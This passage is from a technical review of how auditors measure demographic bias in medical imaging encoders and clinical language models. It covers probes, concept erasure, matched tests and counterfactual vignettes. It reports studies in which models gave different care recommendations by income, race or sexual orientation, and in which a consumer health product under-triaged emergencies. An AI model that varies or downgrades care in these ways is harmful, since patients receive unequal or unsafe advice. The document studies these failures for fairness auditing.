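Yang and colleagues also measured error rates. On 666 CheXpert radiographs, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed the radiologists at finding several conditions (its AUROC for pleural effusion was 0.94), but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than the radiologists' rate did. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly classified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients. Among women, this error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

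In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and between young and old adults by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some of these gaps are based on very few people. The largest, 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, comes from 163 images in total, and probably only a handful of those show young adults.

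Yang and colleagues also tested an ordinary supervised network that was about as accurate as CheXzero. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the supervised network generally had smaller gaps on the four datasets from other sources. They suggest that demographic encoding might drive the gaps. A probe can't confirm this, because it measures whether a model encodes demographic information, not whether the model's predictions depend on it.

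### Where the signal comes from

Radiologists can't see race in a chest radiograph, so it isn't obvious what a probe for race detects. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, while image models still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, breast density and age together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model using the image.

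Some of the signal comes from how staff take the x-ray. Lotter showed in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that acquisition settings affect race prediction, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. The view is a major factor. Patients who can't stand usually have their x-ray taken from the front, in bed, with a portable machine. If that happens more often in one racial group, an encoder that encodes the view will carry some information about race.

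Auditors still need to check plausible explanations of this kind. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that a higher collarbone was associated with a lower predicted probability that the patient was Black. The expert panel linked high collarbones to portable images and would have expected a higher probability.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried to remove some of the racial signal. They trained a disease model on frontal views from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, then froze it and added a head to predict race. The head's AUROC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. When they repeated the process with images cropped to the lungs, the AUROC fell to 0.59 on CheXpert and stayed the same on MIMIC-CXR. They interpreted the drop as reduced encoding, but the head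 was trained only on MIMIC-CXR, so it may just have transferred less well to CheXpert. They also cite work in which a count of the grey values in a radiograph, without any information about shapes, was enough to predict race better than chance.

In heart MRI, much of the information about race comes from outside the heart. According to *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, classifiers could still tell Black from White patients accurately after researchers had removed the heart from the image, and did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. The most informative regions included fat under the skin and image artefacts.

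The balance seems different for the brain. Avci and colleagues split each MRI scan into an image that keeps the anatomy and an embedding of the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained separate networks to predict demographics from each. These networks measure what is in the scans, not what a particular foundation model encodes. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average share of each group that the network classified correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

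| | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, three datasets pooled | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Race, three datasets pooled | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Sex, trained on one dataset (OASIS), tested on another (HCP) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Race, trained on OASIS, tested on HCP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Contrast helped prediction within the pooled data but not on the new dataset, where anatomy kept most of its predictive value. The two were not fully separated, since a probe on the anatomy images could still identify the scanner and protocol 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. The anatomy images also went through a much larger network than the contrast embeddings did. One of the three datasets has only 84 Black participants, so its race results are uncertain.

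The age results also need a baseline. In HCP, age predictions from the original scans were off by 2.67 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone would be off by about 2.8 years, because the participants' ages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 years.

The largest map of this kind, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), used 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The researchers ran a frozen encoder on small tiles of each slide and trained a head that combined the encoder's outputs to predict each attribute. Averaged over organs, the AUROC was 0.83 for sex (excluding breast tissue and sex-specific organs such as the prostate), 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The pancreas had the lowest score for all three attributes, and skin had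 the highest for race, at 0.79.

Some diseases are more common in some groups, so differences in diagnosis could have produced these scores. When the team recomputed the AUROC among cases with similar diagnoses, it fell by only 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. The race signal in skin could come from pigment or from differences in who gets a biopsy and for what. The age scores may be slightly too high because the team split the age data by case instead of by patient.

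A probe's score can depend on how the probe is trained, not only on the model being tested. When the researchers balanced the demographic groups and trained the head on small groups of cases instead of one case at a time, the average score for sex dropped from 0.82 to 0.70, although the encoder and the slides were the same.

### Comparing scores between studies

A probe score belongs to a particular combination of images, encoder, probe and cohort, and changing any one of them can move it.

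| What differs | What stays the same | Attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: pancreas or stomach tissue | Pathology encoder, type of head | Sex | 0.59 or 0.97 |
| Encoder: BiomedCLIP or RAD-DINO | CheXpert patients, linear probe | Race | 0.68 or 0.78 |
| Probe: linear or MLP | MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR patients | Sex | 0.59 or 0.94 |
| Cohort: CheXpert or NIH-CXR14 | BiomedCLIP, linear probe | Age | 0.78 or 0.72 |

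Scores for race are the hardest to compare because studies use different categories. CheXpert's labels include Hispanic patients in the racial groups, and Askari and Golnari excluded everyone listed as "Other" or "Unknown". Sutariya and Petersen treated Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Yang and colleagues used Asian, Black, White and "others", with "others" making up a fifth of their MIMIC-CXR images. At Mount Sinai, Chen and colleagues had an "Other" group that combined Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian patients with anyone else who didn't fit, and the head could barely distinguish this group from the rest. A score near chance for such a mixed group doesn't mean the encoder holds no information about the people in it.

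Labels are also missing or wrong. Mount Sinai had no usable race label for 19% of patients, compared with under 1% for sex, and those patients may well differ from the others. As for wrong labels, suppose that a share e of the labels in each of two equally large groups is wrong at random. A probe with a true AUROC of A will then appear to have

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

so if one label in ten is wrong, a true 0.90 shows up as 0.82. Errors that aren't random, for instance because one hospital's staff guess a patient's race and another's ask, can push the score in either direction.

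## Does a model that encodes demographics use them to predict disease?

How accurately a demographic attribute can be read from a model's embeddings is a poor guide to how much the model uses it to predict disease. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could read patients' sex from chest X-ray embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex from the embeddings made disease predictions worse by less than 0.001. Removing age or heart failure, which were harder to read, made the predictions worse by more.

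Their test is a form of concept erasure. The auditor trains a new disease head on the erased embeddings and computes

dependence = AUROC before erasure − AUROC after erasure

on patients who played no part in training either head. Feature access is enough for this.

### Removing an attribute from an embedding

The simplest method is residualisation. For each number in the embedding, the auditor fits a regression that predicts it from the attribute, then subtracts the prediction:

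z′ = z − (α + βa)

Here z is the embedding, a is the attribute (say, 1 for women and 0 for men), and α and β are lists of regression coefficients, each the same length as the embedding. For sex, this subtracts the average female embedding from every woman's and the average male embedding from every man's, so both groups have the same average. The auditor has to know a for every patient, including those in the test set.

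In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) erased demographic information from the embeddings of Google's chest X-ray encoder. The encoder's weights were still closed, but a set of its MIMIC-CXR embeddings was already public. A linear probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.979 before erasure and 0.507 afterwards. Average disease AUROC fell by only 1.39%, from 0.789.

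In a regression of the disease scores on age, sex and race before erasure, each extra ten years of age raised the predicted odds of pleural effusion by about 52%, and the predicted odds for Black patients were half those for White patients. Neither figure shows that the model misused demographics, because the regression didn't adjust for which patients actually had an effusion. All the coefficients were exactly zero after erasure, but the erasure method guarantees this mathematically.

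LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs the attribute only while the auditor fits the eraser. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give it as a single formula:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Reading from the right, the auditor subtracts the average embedding μ, then applies W, which "whitens" the result by rescaling it so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part along directions correlated with the attribute (a single direction, for sex). W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the auditor subtracts the result from the original embedding. No other linear eraser that removes this correlation changes the embeddings less, measured by average squared distance.

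After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than one that gives everybody the same answer. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser. In the earlier two-number example of what linear probes miss, men and women already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing and a small MLP would still identify everyone's sex.

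The measured loss in performance depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Both methods removed the attribute, but the older one removed more useful information along with it. As a control, they removed random directions, which left the error at 0.69.

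### What removing 24 attributes cost

Kim and colleagues used 230,697 frontal radiographs from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. Because the dataset can be linked to hospital diagnosis codes, they could test 20 illnesses and habits alongside age, sex, race and body-mass index. They residualised one attribute at a time in the embeddings of six open encoders, none pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, and retrained linear heads for ten findings, which gave 1,440 measurements of dependence.

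| Attribute | How well a probe reads it | Association with findings, average \|log OR\| | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUROC 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | 0.091 | <0.001 |

The odds ratio (OR) is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among patients without it. Its logarithm is zero when the attribute and the finding are unrelated. Across the 1,440 measurements, |log OR| explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence, and the loss in AUROC was about 0.02 larger for an attribute that doubled the odds of a finding than for one unrelated to it. Among the attributes with two categories, adding the probe's score explained a further 0.6% of the variance.

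Race doesn't fit this pattern well. Its average association with the findings is about as strong as age's, but removing it reduced performance an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues say that race is associated with only a few of the findings, and largely through other illnesses. The comparison may also be uneven. They split age at the median to compute its odds ratio but removed it as a continuous number, so the odds ratio probably understates how informative age is.

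The ranking of the 24 attributes was almost the same for all six encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 between every pair. The choice of encoder explained no detectable extra variance, although with only six encoders a contribution of less than about 2% could have gone unnoticed. If closed encoders behave like these open ones, dependence reflects the patients used to train the head more than the developer's pretraining. In a frozen-feature audit, the auditor trains the head, so a hospital with different patients could get a different result from the same encoder.

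The large drop in performance from removing heart failure is little evidence of bias. Heart failure often comes with an enlarged heart and fluid in and around the lungs, so erasing it also erases information a head uses to detect those findings. The diagnosis codes may also be partly circular, since doctors assign them at discharge and may have used the radiograph to reach the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues checked for this circularity by repeating the regression on 19 attributes that doctors don't diagnose from chest images, and the slope barely changed (0.027 instead of 0.029). They describe dependence as an association and don't claim it shows what causes a prediction.

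A dependence near zero doesn't rule out every kind of use. After residualisation, an MLP could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a non-linear head could have used both. With a non-linear erasure method, erasing sex or race still reduced disease-prediction performance less than erasing any of the other three attributes tested, though the reduction was slightly above zero.

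The erasure itself may have created some of the signal the MLP detected. Residualisation shifts each embedding by an amount that depends on the patient's recorded attribute, and that shift can remain detectable. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a similar method made an attribute easier for an MLP to predict among patients with the same diagnosis, raising AUROC by 0.07 to 0.14 over the untouched embeddings.

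### A cost without any use

He and colleagues also prove that if an attribute is associated with a disease, erasing it must either distort the scores of a linear head or leave the head with no linear disease signal. This makes it hard to treat a drop in AUROC after erasure as evidence that the model used the attribute.

Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have a disease, and that a linear head scores diseased patients 2 points higher than healthy ones at any age. This head makes no use of age. Older patients nevertheless score 0.6 points higher on average, because more of them are ill. Complete linear erasure of age makes the average score of every linear head equal in both groups. If the head still separates the sick from the healthy by 2 points, the scores of older patients have to fall by 0.6 points relative to those of younger patients in the same state of health.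 In general the shift is

−(π₁ − π₀)d

where π₁ and π₀ are the disease rates in the two groups and d is the distance between diseased and healthy scores.

In this example, overall AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.885 if the two age groups are the same size and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By the definition above, the head's dependence on age is 0.036, although the head never used age. The whole loss comes from comparing older patients with younger ones, and the ranking within each age group stays the same.

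Erasing an attribute that is correlated with a disease can make a linear head much worse at detecting that disease in real radiographs. He et al. used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, from RAD-DINO embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. Erasure cut a linear head's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between images with and without a tube. An MLP head lost only 0.021 because it could recover most of the disease signal non-linearly. Most diseases are much more weakly associated with age and sex than collapsed lung is with chest tubes, so erasing age or sex should force smaller losses.

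The forced loss probably accounts for part of the link between odds ratios and dependence, because it grows with the association between attribute and disease. Some link would therefore appear even if the heads used none of the attributes.

### Matching patients on age and sex

*Shortcut or Overlap?*, by Ritvij Sharma, describes two reasons why erasing age could lower AUROC for glaucoma. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so a head may have learned the shortcut of calling older-looking eyes glaucomatous. But glaucoma and ageing also both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If the disease makes an eye look older, erasing age will also erase some of the disease, which Sharma calls an overlap. When age no longer predicts who has the disease, erasure should lower AUROC only if there is an overlap, because the shortcut no longer helps the head.

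The test has four steps.

1. Find the direction in the embeddings that separates men from women and the one that separates patients aged 60 or over from younger ones. Remove both, retrain a linear head and record the cost.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years. Retrain and erase again, using only these pairs.
3. Randomly reassign age and sex among the patients, erase the directions that result, and record that cost. Do this 20 times and subtract the average from the cost in step 2. What remains is the excess.
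4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 20 different random pairings.

Step 3 is needed because removing any two directions can lower performance somewhat. In an early layer of one encoder, erasing age and sex lowered performance on matched patients by 0.023, but erasing shuffled demographics lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop is not evidence of a large overlap between demographic and disease information.

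Sharma calls a result an overlap if the excess averages at least 0.001 and is positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings. A result is a shortcut if erasure significantly worsened disease prediction in the full dataset but the excess is zero or negative, or is positive in at most 10 pairings. Each range below covers three open encoders.

| Disease and dataset | Pairs (age and sex, or age only for PAPILA) | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
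|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH chest X-rays | 1,494 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Pleural effusion, NIH chest X-rays | 3,030 | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

Erasure reduced performance most on PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs. Its healthy volunteers are younger than its glaucoma patients, so age is an easy way to tell them apart. When patients were paired with volunteers of similar age, erasure caused no detectable drop in performance for any of the three encoders. The heads could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80, whereas predictions from age and sex alone were no better than chance.

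For an enlarged heart, a small loss in performance remained after age matching in at least 18 of 20 pairings for every encoder. An auditor who matched only on age would have called this an overlap. The loss disappeared when the pairs also had the same sex, so Sharma attributes it to a sex shortcut. This is consistent with the near-zero loss that Kim and colleagues reported from removing sex, because they averaged over ten findings and sex may matter for one or two of them.

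A test that never finds an overlap might be unable to detect one, so Sharma tried it on cases with known answers. In the first, choosing younger controls for ODIR-5K widened the age gap between diseased and healthy eyes from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The performance loss for RETFound, a retinal encoder, rose from 0.030 to 0.058 in the full data, but the excess on matched pairs hardly changed (0.006 and 0.005). So the matching removes confounding by age.

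In the second, Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the embeddings of diseased patients along the age direction. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess of 0.007 in retinal images and 0.024 in chest X-rays. The full-data performance drop in the retinal case was 0.125, so the test detected only a small part of the overlap. Retrained heads can rebuild most of an erased signal from other directions correlated with it. The test didn't detect an overlap that Sharma planted by making the disease label depend on the eye's apparent age in the encoder's embeddings.

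The third case was a pure age shortcut, which should give no excess. RETFound gave none, but with DINOv2 the test falsely detected an overlap in three of six attempts, with excesses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 AUROC as the test's resolution limit. That may be slightly too low, since one variant with tighter age matching gave a false excess of 0.006. It is certainly too low for PAPILA, where results from 79 pairs are noisy and RETFound's excess ranged from −0.041 to 0.006 depending on the pairing.

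The data therefore contain no large overlap of the kind the test can detect. It is less clear whether everything else is a shortcut. The forced loss that He and colleagues describe also vanishes when disease is equally common at every age, so a head that ignored age could show a loss on the full data but none on matched pairs, and the test would indicate a shortcut.

Cataract in ODIR-5K might be such a case. Erasure lowered AUROC by 0.010 to 0.012 in the full data and by essentially nothing on matched pairs, which would count as a shortcut by the rule above. But the heads still reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on matched pairs, and Sharma concludes that they didn't depend on age.

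The conclusion about PAPILA has better support. The ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were, on average, 15 years older than those with the ten lowest scores. An optic disc measurement that doctors use to check for glaucoma was similar in both groups. The paper also offers statistics for auditors who have only scores, and finds that fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut.

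An auditor with access to a closed encoder's features could run the matched test on it. The main results used features from two-thirds of the way through each network, which a developer's endpoint wouldn't normally return, but the age-matched results at the final layer were similar. Finding enough patients to match would be harder, because groups that are rare in the test set, or for which age or sex is missing, will give too few pairs.

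### Does erasure make error rates more equal?

Even if a head uses age, removing age may not make the head fairer. The two most directly relevant studies seem to disagree on this.

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase linear information about sex, race and age together from the embeddings of CheXpert patients, then trained MLP heads. They measured underdiagnosis with the "no finding" label at a shared threshold and compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80.

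| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| MLP probe, age (AUROC) | 0.820 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| MLP probe, sex (AUROC) | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

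On BiomedCLIP, erasure reduced the gap for patients under 40 by two thirds and lowered overall AUROC by about 0.02. The gap shrank in all three training runs, although three runs give only a rough confidence interval. The change in the gap between Black and White patients could be due to chance. After erasure, sex could still be predicted almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings.

Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together and found no such benefit. Overall AUROC fell by 0.026, while the AUROC gaps between the sexes and between age groups widened by an average of 0.0003, which is indistinguishable from no change. Removing race narrowed the AUROC gap between racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070, but also removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

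| | Askari and Golnari | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,000 from CheXpert | 60,518 from MIMIC-CXR |
| Erasure | LEACE | Residualisation |
| Head | MLP | Linear |
| Labels | "No finding" | Ten findings, excluding "no finding" |
| Gap | Missed disease at a shared threshold | AUROC within each group |

The choice of measure could explain most of the disagreement about age. We can extend the invented example above by setting the shared threshold midway between the average scores of diseased and healthy patients, and adding a second head that gives older patients 0.6 extra points.

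| Linear head | Disease missed, younger | Disease missed, older | AUROC within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.6 points for older patients | 24% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Ignores age | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| After complete erasure of age | 10% | 24% | 0.92 |

Erasure shifts one group's scores relative to the other's, which a comparison of AUROCs can't detect. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) similarly found that none of 299 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but 259 had one in false positive rate on MIMIC-CXR.

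The last row of the example also shows how erasure can overshoot when one group really is ill more often, because the groups' average scores should then differ. Something similar may have happened with BiomedCLIP. Before erasure, patients aged 80 or over were underdiagnosed slightly less often than those aged 60 to 80 (a gap of −0.027), but afterwards they were underdiagnosed slightly more often (0.035).

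The type of head doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Erasure forces this shift on linear heads, but an MLP can undo some of it by relearning age from any remaining non-linear traces, so the effect should be smaller with the MLP heads that Askari and Golnari used. Their results fit this, since the gap closed much less on RAD-DINO, where an MLP could still recover more information about the patient's age, but they tested only two encoders. Linear heads can also show a change in error rates. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a linear classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, though it rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier.

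The data may matter more, because MIMIC-CXR has many patients from intensive care and emergency departments, and the association between age and disease could differ from that in CheXpert. Askari and Golnari found a different pattern of gaps in a third dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, but didn't test erasure on it. Weber and colleagues did see most AUROC gaps shrink after residualisation in data that included MIMIC-CXR, but their MIMIC-CXR test set had only 257 patients, seven of them Asian.

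The two studies agree more about race than they appear to, since neither found a clear benefit from erasure. The gap of about 0.07 that Kim and colleagues report also partly reflects how they measured it. For each finding, they took the difference between the best and worst of four racial groups, which is never negative and grows with noise in the smaller groups. The four groups' average AUROCs across findings differed by at most 0.015, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

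It's also unclear whether the younger patients in CheXpert were better off overall. Lowering their "no finding" scores means missing less disease, but it should also mean more false alarms. Askari and Golnari don't report how often healthy patients of each age were wrongly flagged. Kim and colleagues give error rates at a threshold, and the gaps in those rates are larger than the AUROC gaps (0.14 to 0.17 for age and race), but they appear to have measured them only before erasure. Both kinds of gap come from the same scores, so an auditor with feature access can compute both, before and after erasure.

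## What can be learned when a model returns only scores or text?

An auditor who receives only disease scores can't train a probe or erase anything, but can still check whether the scores follow age. *Shortcut or Overlap?* proposes two statistics for this, both of which need a test set with diagnoses and ages. The first is

ρ = rank correlation between disease score and age, among patients without the disease

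The auditor ranks the healthy patients once by score and once by age. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Diseased patients have to be left out because, if older people are ill more often, even a perfect detector will give them higher scores on average. The second statistic is

D = AUROC on all patients − AUROC on age-matched patients

where the matched patients are diseased and healthy people paired by age, as in the matched erasure test. If D is large, the model owes some of its AUROC to telling older people from younger ones.

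These statistics have one advantage over erasure. In the invented example above, ρ and D are both zero for the head that never used age, even though erasing age lowered its AUROC. For the head that gives older patients 0.6 extra points, ρ is positive and D is about 0.015.

Sharma calculated ρ for linear heads on frozen open encoders, which here stand in for closed disease detectors. Each range covers three encoders.

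| Disease and dataset | ρ | AUROC of the disease score for identifying people aged 60 or over, among those without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH chest X-rays | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Pleural effusion, NIH chest X-rays | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.63 to 0.66 |

For RETFound, D was 0.042 on PAPILA and 0.012 on ODIR-5K. Both statistics are higher on PAPILA, where age is more closely tied to the diagnosis.

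They don't show where the dependence comes from, though. Ageing also changes the optic disc, so a head that relied only on signs of glaucoma could still give older healthy eyes higher scores, which would raise both ρ and D. Some older people in the healthy group may also have undiagnosed early disease. The matched erasure test could help separate these explanations, but it requires embeddings.

ρ also does not measure how much the dependence matters. It is nearly as high for pleural effusion as for glaucoma on PAPILA, although erasing age and sex reduced the performance of the effusion heads much less.

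### One case, several patients

Assistants that answer in text usually give no score that auditors could use in correlations, so auditors test them with counterfactual vignettes. They write a short clinical case and send it several times, changing only the patient's demographics. If the answers differ consistently over many cases, the changed words must be causing the difference.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) includes the case of a 38-year-old with sudden pain from the left flank to the groin, vomiting and blood in the urine, which suggests a kidney stone. Young and Matthews asked each model to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a class of painkiller. An auditor could also ask which tests to do and what else could explain the symptoms.

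| Change to the case | Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| White man to Black man | Any of them | No |
| Man to woman | How bad is the pain? | No |
| Man to woman | Which tests come first? | Yes: a pregnancy test, before a CT scan |
| Man to woman | Which painkiller? | Possibly: some are unsafe in pregnancy |
| Aged 38 to aged 78 | What else could it be? | Yes: a leaking aortic aneurysm can feel like a kidney stone |

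A model that recommended the same tests for the man and the woman would pass a simple check for identical answers, but its recommendation would be wrong for the woman. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore distinguishes the ability to change an answer when the clinical facts change from the ability to keep it when only race and sex descriptors change.

It's best to decide which differences are acceptable before seeing the model's answers, because it is easy to find a plausible medical excuse afterwards. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the clinically defensible direction of difference for particular pairs of attribute and decision.

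### Audits of closed assistants

Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a statement from their institution, Mount Sinai. TechTarget reported that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the backgrounds were 31 identities plus a control. The models included proprietary and open ones.

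The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, an article that summarises the study, adds that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. It reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

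In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. They found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, and apparently worse results on several measures.

Young and Matthews' audit is probably the strongest from 2026 that includes closed models, and it found very little bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Three of the models were closed, namely GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each of these gave 3,120 answers about 56 cases. The researchers wrote six of the cases with an AI model's help and took the other 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Half the Q-Pain prompts stated race and sex, while the others conveyed race only through a first name and sex through the name and pronouns.

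None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a weaker correction applied within each configuration. All six came from open models, and in each one a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points out of 10.

Young and Matthews are less certain about opioids. In 9 of 238 comparisons on Q-Pain, they couldn't rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also offered one to White men at least 95% of the time, so no other group's rate could be much higher. All three closed models are small and fairly old, so their makers' best models might behave differently.

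The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. Patients described as white men received the high dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

These results don't necessarily contradict the *Nature Medicine* study. Young and Matthews asked only about pain, and they didn't vary income, housing or sexual orientation, which produced some of the most striking differences in the earlier work. Where the two studies overlap, the models recommended more care for Black patients whenever either study found a difference. In American hospitals, by contrast, Black patients have tended to get less pain treatment.

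Researchers have audited a closed consumer product as well as the models behind such products. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026, with 60 scenarios, each under 16 conditions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the cases physicians considered emergencies. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. But when someone in the scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were nearly 12 times as high. The study collected only one answer per scenario and condition, 960 in total, so it could easily have missed a small demographic effect.

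### Answers that change by themselves

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an answer can change even when the patient's details stay the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running each of 16 cases ten times with identical wording. A model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 made different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for whether to escalate to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, which the prompt didn't define. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

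They call this rate the instability floor. If a model makes a yes-or-no recommendation with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When the auditor compares one answer for each of two patient identities, the expected share of cases in which the answers differ is

flip rate = average of the two floors + δ²

where δ is the difference between the two probabilities. Because δ is squared, a flip rate can hide a serious bias. Suppose a model offers an opioid 50% of the time when a patient is White and 60% of the time when the patient is Black. The floors are 50% and 48%, and the flip rate is 50%, just one point above their average. An auditor who compared only these rates would probably conclude that race made no difference.

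The direction of the flips is much more informative. In 1,000 such cases, the model would offer an opioid only to the Black version of the patient about 300 times and only to the White version about 200 times. Without bias, the two counts should be about equal, and chance would almost never produce so uneven a split. The exact McNemar test compares these two counts and needs only one answer for each version of a case. It can still miss biases that run in opposite directions in different cases.

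The *Nature Medicine* team ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. This gives auditors limited reassurance because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the overall percentages can stay the same while many individual answers flip.

Auditors can reduce the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how freely the model departs from its most likely next word. This setting made three of four models on the researchers' own computer fully repeatable, but an open model on a company's server still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Servers process several people's requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in the calculations.

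The choice of names also adds noise. Young and Matthews used two names for each group in the cases they wrote. Gemma 3, an open model, rated the pain of the other groups 0.13 points higher than that of a White man named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of one named Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, the results would have suggested a small bias against White men.

### Attributes stated in words and inferred from images

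A vignette tests how a model responds to an attribute the auditor states. A model that is given a radiograph without patient details can respond only to what it infers from the image, so auditing it requires a different experiment.

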